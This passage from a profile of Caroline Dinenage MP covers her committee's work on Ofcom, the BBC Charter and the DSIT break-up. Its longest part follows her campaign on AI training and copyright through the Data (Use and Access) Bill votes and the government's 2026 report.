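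The letters are decent evidence that the event had not bought her silence. They do not fully answer the complaint, because a chair also has to look independent to people who never read her correspondence. In *Conflict of interest?*, the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale later made a broader criticism of the same kind. It counted more than £13,000 in hospitality she had accepted since becoming chair, and quoted transparency campaigners who thought such gifts risked compromising the committee's members.

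### Digital policy returns to the committee

When Dinenage first stood for the chair, the committee had just lost a large part of its remit. In February 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, moved digital policy from DCMS to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The committee dropped "Digital" from its name in April, three weeks before she won.

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, reversed this in July 2026. He abolished DSIT and divided its work among three parts of government, which the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), describes:

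| Area of policy | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service | DCMS, which became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport again |
| Science and innovation | The business department, under a new name |
| AI strategy, AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute | The Cabinet Office |

The government argued that the old boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media had disappeared, so one department should oversee them all. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government wrote that she thought breaking up DSIT was a mistake. She noted that most of the work was going back to where it had been before 2023, just after DSIT had got through the disruption of being set up, and that such reorganisations could cost hundreds of millions of pounds. She also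 worried that the minister for AI would now answer to two departments, neither of which housed the Government Digital Service.

In August, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, complained that ministers had still not confirmed where DSIT's teams would go, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). By September, DCMS had an interim management structure that included teams for broadband, cyber security, digital skills and online harms (DCMS, 2026).

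Dinenage's committee was still using its old name on 13 July but had restored "Digital" to it by 16 September. Its remit now resembles her old ministerial brief, plus telecoms and the media. The main omission is AI strategy. In October she wrote to a DCMS minister to ask who was in charge of AI and copyright.

After the change, Dinenage chaired the committee's hearing with Ofcom on 20 October 2026, which Onwurah attended as a guest. Dinenage had sat in earlier that year when Onwurah's committee questioned Sir Ian Cheshire before he became Ofcom's chair.

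Cheshire told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that online safety work had transformed Ofcom, which had added 450 staff. He said the regulator would need more resources, particularly for the government's planned ban on social media for under-16s. Dinenage reminded him that Ofcom's primary duty was to the British public and asked what more it should do to demonstrate that. He offered to publish measures of whether children were safer.

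### Correcting Ofcom's evidence

The same hearing led to a sharper exchange about GB News. On 15 November 2025 the channel had shown Turner's interview with President Trump in two programmes, *The Late Show Live* and *The Weekend*, and viewers had complained to Ofcom about both. Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told the MPs that it had investigated one programme and was now investigating the other.

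The first half of that was wrong. Ofcom had made only an initial assessment of *The Late Show Live* and decided not to investigate. Dawes set out the facts in a letter on 26 October, and Dinenage replied the next day. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Work of Ofcom evidence session* (2026), she called it "disappointing" that Dawes had not explicitly acknowledged the apparent error, and asked her to confirm that the record needed correcting.

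Dinenage also questioned how long Ofcom had taken to act on a complaint about *The Weekend*. Ofcom received the complaint on 11 December but thought it was about the other programme, and did not open an investigation until 24 April 2026, more than four months later. It aims to finish an initial assessment within 15 working days. Dawes had told the MPs that the response was "pretty quick". Dinenage asked who had misread the complaint and how the mistake was discovered, and set a deadline of 9 November for a reply.

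This was a better use of the chair's position than the Rumble letter. She held Ofcom, a public regulator, to its published procedures and left it to judge GB News. The questioning had also already established that MPs were given inaccurate information at the hearing.

### The BBC Charter

The committee's largest inquiry of 2026 was about the BBC's Royal Charter, which sets out how the corporation is governed, regulated and funded. The next charter is due to take effect in 2028. The MPs first heard evidence on 19 May, from the playwright James Graham and the journalist Marina Hyde. In July they questioned the BBC's director-general, Matt Brittin, and its chair, Samir Shah, and finished with Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary.

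The committee reported on 1 October. Its most contentious proposals concerned the licence fee, the £180 a year that households pay to watch live television or use the BBC's iPlayer. Households that watch only on-demand programmes from other services currently do not have to pay. The MPs wanted the fee reduced and extended to cover more than television, according to Moss (2026) in *BBC licence fee costs should reduce and cover more than TV*. Spreading the cost over more people could make both possible.

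They also proposed a permanent charter, as Cooper-Fiske reported in *MPs recommend BBC charter renewal scrapped and licence fee extended beyond TV* (2026). Charters normally last about ten years, so the BBC regularly has to negotiate its future with the government. A permanent charter would reduce the pressure of those negotiations, but Parliament and the public would lose a regular occasion to rethink what the BBC is for.

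The committee wanted to end political appointments to the BBC's board for similar reasons. Its *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) also recommended that the BBC earn more commercially and take on a formal duty to combat misinformation. Dinenage warned that the alternative was "managed decline". She told the BBC to stop outbidding commercial rivals for foreign programmes such as *Suits* and *Scooby Doo*.

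At the end of November, The Sunday Times reported that the government was considering a version of the wider fee. From 2028, subscribers to Netflix, Disney+ and similar services would have to pay it even if they never watched the BBC, but YouTube would be exempt. The charge would stay at £180, without the reduction that the committee wanted.

*PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"* (Hibbs, 2026) reports that more than 600,000 people signed a petition against the idea. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, attacked the principle of a wider fee, saying families should choose whether to spend their money on Netflix or the BBC. A committee chaired by Dinenage, one of her own MPs, had endorsed that principle two months earlier. Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that everyone in the country benefited from the BBC to some degree, but that the government had not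 yet decided how to fund it.

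## AI and copyright, 2023 to 2026

Companies train generative AI models, which produce text, images or music on request, on very large collections of existing work. Developers usually collect this work with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and downloads what it finds. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the material well, for example the next word in a sentence. The finished model can sometimes reproduce passages from the works, although it is not an archive of them. Developers have to copy the works before training, and in the UK copying a protected work generally requires the owner's permission.

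UK law has an exception for text and data mining, meaning computer analysis of large amounts of material, but it covers only non-commercial research. Much of the dispute is about whether to widen it. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Rt Hon Lisa Nandy MP* (2026) lists four options that ministers compared in March 2026:

| Option | What an AI company could do with a protected work |
|---|---|
| Keep the present law | Copy it in the UK only with permission, unless an existing exception applies |
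| Strengthen copyright | Train on it only under a licence |
| Broad text and data mining exception | Train on it without permission or payment |
| Exception with an opt-out | Train on it unless the owner has reserved the right |

An opt-out moves the burden from the developer to the copyright owner, who has to reserve the right in a form that crawlers can read. Website owners can already use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. The file also covers only one site, so it doesn't protect a photographer's pictures on other people's sites. The EU has had an opt-out since its 2019 copyright directive. As a minister, Dinenage defended Britain's decision not to adopt that directive.

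Training-data transparency would require developers to disclose which works they used and how they obtained them. This would not in itself change whether any copying was lawful, but copyright owners can hardly sue a company or charge it for using their work if they cannot find out whether it did. Dinenage came to treat disclosure as the most important demand.

### The code of practice that never appeared

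The Conservative government proposed a broad copyright exception for AI in 2022, when Dinenage was a backbencher, then retreated after protests from the creative industries. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee wanted to prevent its revival. In *Connected tech* (2023), published on 30 August, three months after Dinenage became chair, the MPs told ministers to abandon the plan and warned that it risked reducing the arts to mere "inputs" for AI development (Mann, 2023, *MPs call for AI copyright exemption rethink*).

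The government agreed, confirming that the broad exception would not go ahead and promising a code of practice on copyright and AI within months, according to SCL's *UK government response to CMS AI and creative technology report published* (January 2024). A working group of AI companies and rights holders was supposed to write the code, but in February 2024 ministers announced that the group would not be able to agree on one.

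Dinenage blames the AI companies, which she says "walked away". She thinks developers acting in bad faith were content with the status quo because they already had the works and expected to lose nothing by refusing to talk. This is only her side of the dispute, but a company that trains on unlicensed work does have little to gain from a voluntary code under which it would pay, at least while owners cannot prove what it has used.

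The committee returned to creators' incomes in 2024, in its Creator Remuneration report. One of its proposals was the Smart Fund, into which manufacturers would pay a small fraction of the value of every device they sold that can copy or store creative work. The fund would compensate creators and performers for copying by consumers, not for AI companies' use of their work in training. Dinenage says that without the fund, British creators also risk losing payments from abroad, because countries with such schemes expect similar treatment in return.

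Ministers have not ruled the fund out. They told the committee that people may be making fewer private copies because of streaming, and that they wanted more research. This is a fair point about music, since many listeners now subscribe instead of copying discs. The committee had more success with its call for a champion for freelancers in the creative industries. The government had appointed the first Freelance Champions by September 2026, more than two years after that call.

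### Five clauses on 7 May 2025

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 opened a new consultation in December. Its preferred option, a copyright exception with an opt-out, infuriated the creative industries. In February 2025 Dinenage's committee and the Commons science committee wrote a joint letter about the need to assess the options' economic effects.

Opponents then tried to attach their demands to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with matters such as digital identity checks and a register of underground pipes and cables. The government had not meant the bill to cover copyright, but Baroness Kidron, a film-maker and peer, persuaded the Lords to add clauses on AI and copyright. The government removed them in the Commons, and on 7 May Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, tried to add similar ones.

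Dinenage spoke in favour of Collins's new clauses 2 to 5 and new clause 20, which came from the Conservative front bench. According to the Hansard text in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), she began with the size of the creative industries, which she said provided nearly 2.5 million jobs. She objected to the idea that creators were Luddites, saying they wanted to use AI responsibly and "do not want to be replaced by it". Chris Bryant, the minister in charge of the bill, interrupted to say that no minister thought creators were Luddites.

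New clause 2 would have required operators of crawlers and AI models with links to the UK to comply with UK copyright law. Dinenage called this "self-evident", saying the law was already perfectly clear and developers just sometimes disliked it. This understated the clause, which would have applied UK law wherever in the world the copying took place, according to the full wording reproduced by Westminster Brief. That would have been a considerable extension, because copyright law normally applies only within a country's borders and companies train many of the largest models abroad.

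New clause 3 would have required operators to publish each crawler's name, owner and purpose, and to say who received the material it collected. They would also have had to use separate crawlers for search engines and AI training. When one crawler does both, a newspaper that blocks it to keep articles out of a model may also disappear from search results. Dinenage cited a joint hearing with the science committee, at which MPs heard that thousands of crawlers were targeting publishers and that many, perhaps most, ignored robots.txt. She said some developers bought the material from companies that had scraped it, so that they could deny scraping it themselves.

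New clause 4 would have required developers to disclose, with monthly updates, the web addresses their crawlers had visited, the sources of their other training data, and enough information to identify individual works. Dinenage pointed out that California had introduced transparency requirements and that developers were not "fleeing silicon valley just yet". This was weak evidence, because the Californian law did not take effect until January 2026 and requires only a summary of the datasets.

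New clause 5, on enforcement, would have let the data protection regulator demand information from AI companies and fine them, including companies based abroad. It would also have let copyright owners sue for damages. Dinenage justified the clause by saying that most creators cannot afford to take on companies with "the best lawyers that money can buy". A regulator that could investigate at its own expense would have partly addressed that problem, but the clause would have given data protection officials a large new job in a field they did not know.

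The Conservatives' new clause 20 was vaguer. Dinenage described it as committing the government to a plan to support creators whose work AI companies had used, with a degree of transparency.

She conceded that all this was coming late. Crawlers had already taken so much, she said, that MPs were close to "shutting the gate after the horse has bolted".

MPs defeated new clause 2 by 286 votes to 88. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025) lists Dinenage as one of only six Conservatives who voted for it, along with John Whittingdale, another former culture minister. The party's other 115 MPs did not vote. The government added its own clauses instead, promising an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI within 12 months.

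### Dinenage against Bryant

Five days later the Lords voted by 272 to 125 for a new disclosure amendment from Kidron, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2025). When the two Houses disagree about a bill, it goes back and forth between them until one gives way. This process, known as ping-pong, gave Dinenage several chances to question ministers in the Commons.

On 14 May Dinenage reminded Bryant that he had told her committee the day before that the best AI needs premium content and that developers have to pay for it. She asked why, in that case, developers should not have to say what content they were using. She alleged, without naming a company, that some developers were pretending to negotiate licences with owners whose work they were scraping. The exchange is in Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Caroline Dinenage contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025).

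She also told him that the government had caused the panic itself by announcing its preference for an opt-out. Under that plan, owners who did nothing would have lost the right to refuse. Bryant said he avoided the term "opt-out" and preferred to call the plan "rights reservation", because it had depended on technical tools that would give owners more control. He admitted that some people would think he was splitting hairs.

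Bryant's main defence of the bill, as he told MPs on 3 June, was that it would not change a single word of copyright law. Dinenage answered that the law was robust but was "being ignored", and asked when the government would hold AI companies to account for "the biggest copyright heist in history".

They were arguing about different things. Bryant was right that the bill left the law unchanged, but that did not help people who could not find out whether anyone had broken it. Calling the copying a "heist", however, implies that it was illegal. On 22 May Dinenage had told Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State for science and technology, that commercial training on UK copyright work is illegal in the UK. That is a reasonable reading of the law for unlicensed copying in Britain, but Kyle had just said that AI models had usually been trained on such material in other countries, where British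 law may not apply. He replied that existing law was "very certain, but it is not fit for purpose", according to the Hansard text published by Parallel Parliament.

Kyle also told MPs that day he no longer believed an opt-out could bring the two sides together. The Commons then rejected another version of Kidron's amendment by 195 votes to 124, according to Beyond the Vote's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2025). The formal reason was that it would cost public money. By convention the Lords do not insist on an amendment rejected for that reason, but they can propose a different one.

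Kidron's replacement amendment, whose opening appears in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, would have required ministers to publish a draft bill on copyright infringement and transparency after their report, rather than imposing disclosure directly. The Lords passed the amendment on 2 June by 242 votes to 116, according to PYMNTS's *UK Government Again Fails to Advance Data Bill in Parliament* (2025).

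Bryant objected on constitutional grounds that no Parliament can bind its successor, and said he knew of no previous bill that had required a future one and specified its contents. Dinenage said he was "dancing on the head of a pin", since all legislation affects those who come later. She did not cite the precedent of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, which required ministers to publish a draft bill on environmental principles within six months and listed what it had to contain. Parliament could also have repealed Kidron's clause at any time. Bryant's better point was that officials were still working through the consultation responses, and that settling the contents of a bill first would make the exercise rather pointless.

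By 10 June the government had offered to produce its reports in nine months instead of 12, and to include enforcement and models trained overseas in them. It also promised two working groups of AI companies and creative businesses, and a separate group for parliamentarians. Dinenage welcomed the amendments but thought them tiny. She had already asked Bryant why AI companies, which had abandoned the last working group, would cooperate this time, and he had answered, "We will make sure that they engage." She now called the parliamentary group "a distraction technique", and accused ministers of "gaslighting" MPs and Bryant of delaying.

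Bryant also wanted to hurry because the EU was reviewing whether British data protection was good enough for personal data to keep flowing freely to the UK, and he said renewing that arrangement depended on settled law. Kidron had already promised to accept whatever the Commons decided. Complete Music Update's *Don’t gaslight MPs warns Caroline Dinenage* (2025) correctly predicted that the Lords would give way.

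Dinenage opposed the government in all four votes below. The figures for 14 May and 10 June come from TheyWorkForYou, and those for 3 June from Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025).

| Date | Question | Result | Dinenage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2025 | Add new clause 2 | Defeated, 88 to 286 | For |
| 14 May 2025 | Reject the Lords' disclosure amendment | Passed, 294 to 168 | Against |
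| 3 June 2025 | Reject the requirement for a draft bill | Passed, 317 to 185 | Against |
| 10 June 2025 | Reject it again and offer faster, wider reports | Passed, 303 to 189 | Against |

Every Conservative who took part in the last three votes was on the same side as Dinenage, so she was ahead of her party only in the first. On 10 June the Scottish National Party MP Pete Wishart accused the Conservatives of having done nothing about the problem in government. Dinenage accused the Commons of "mass amnesia" and cited the earlier working group, but that group had failed and left creators with nothing.

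The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, required the government to publish the report and the economic assessment but did not include a disclosure duty. Bryant told Dinenage that some of the government's commitments had "sprung directly" from her committee's requests, so she had some influence on the Act even though she lost the votes.

### The report of March 2026

Four expert working groups met to discuss technical standards, transparency, licensing and support for creatives, according to a progress statement published by UK Parliament. The statement also lists meetings with MPs in October and peers in November. Ministers published their report on 18 March 2026, the deadline they had set themselves.

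On the same day, Nandy and Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, wrote to Dinenage that the government "no longer has a preferred option". The committee published the letter on 24 March, according to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Letter from Rt Hon Lisa Nandy MP* (2026), and some accounts mistakenly give that as the letter's date. Respondents to the consultation had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out. The ministers would not change copyright law until they were confident that a reform would work for both the economy and the public, and they first wanted to see how licensing, court cases and other countries' laws developed.

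They announced further work on digital replicas (AI imitations of a real person's face or voice), labels for AI-generated content, creators' control over their work, and support for independent creatives.

Ministers had dropped the opt-out but had not ruled out some kind of exception. Technology companies have argued for a broad one. They say a model learns patterns from a work and does not republish it, so training is more like reading than piracy. They also say that no developer could negotiate with the owners of billions of web pages, many of whom are untraceable. If Britain insists on permission, companies can train their models in countries with looser rules, and British creators will still not be paid.

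The last argument is the hardest for Dinenage's side to answer, because so much training already happens abroad. Collins's clauses were meant to address it by applying the duties to any company whose services had links with the UK, but a company might then withhold its models from British customers. The argument about negotiation has weakened because AI companies have begun to sign licences with large rights holders.

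The ministers' letter valued the creative industries at £146 billion a year and the AI sector at £12 billion, though AI was growing much faster. These figures do not show how much a particular copyright rule would raise or lower either value.

Dinenage said that it felt as though the government was going back to square one. When ALCS asked her about the remark in *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer*, an interview published on 23 September 2026, she repeated that things were "no further forward than we were two years ago". This understates the progress on the opt-out, which the government had favoured for months and her side had helped to defeat. Her assessment is fairer on disclosure. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, for a legal duty on developers to reveal their training data. The government replied in August 2026 that it would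 look at "best practice" as part of its review of creators' control.

### What she wanted by autumn 2026

In the September interview Dinenage emphasised licensing more than she had during the debates on the bill. She thought the first agreements between AI companies and rights holders were encouraging, but worried that small and independent creators would miss out. She proposed collective licensing, in which one body negotiates for many rights holders and shares out the fees. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) is such a body, so it had an interest in this proposal. But collective licensing does address the technology companies' complaint that they cannot negotiate with every rights holder separately.

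She was milder about transparency. The interviewer said she had called for much tougher requirements and asked what they might look like in practice. Dinenage replied that the main issue was trust, and that the government should bring technology companies and rights holders together to discuss what measures to adopt. In June 2025 she had mocked ministers for proposing much the same thing. She did not ask for a legal duty in the interview, though she did not say she had given up on one.

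On 13 October, after the break-up of the science and technology department, she wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, media and online safety. The letter, the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), asked six questions:

1. Which minister and department are now responsible for AI and copyright?
2. What is Murray's department doing to make sure that the government's AI strategy reflects copyright and creators' interests?
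3. When will the consultation on digital replicas begin?
4. How far has the government got in setting up a taskforce on labels for AI-generated content, and does it still expect an interim report in the autumn?
5. How is it supporting collective licensing, including for smaller creators?
6. When will it publish its review of creators' control over their work online, including best practice on disclosing training data?

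The government had planned to start the digital replicas consultation in the summer, so it was already late. Dinenage wrote that many creators had been relieved in March when the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option, but that ministers still had not said what regulation they planned, while the technology kept advancing. She asked Murray to reply by 30 October.
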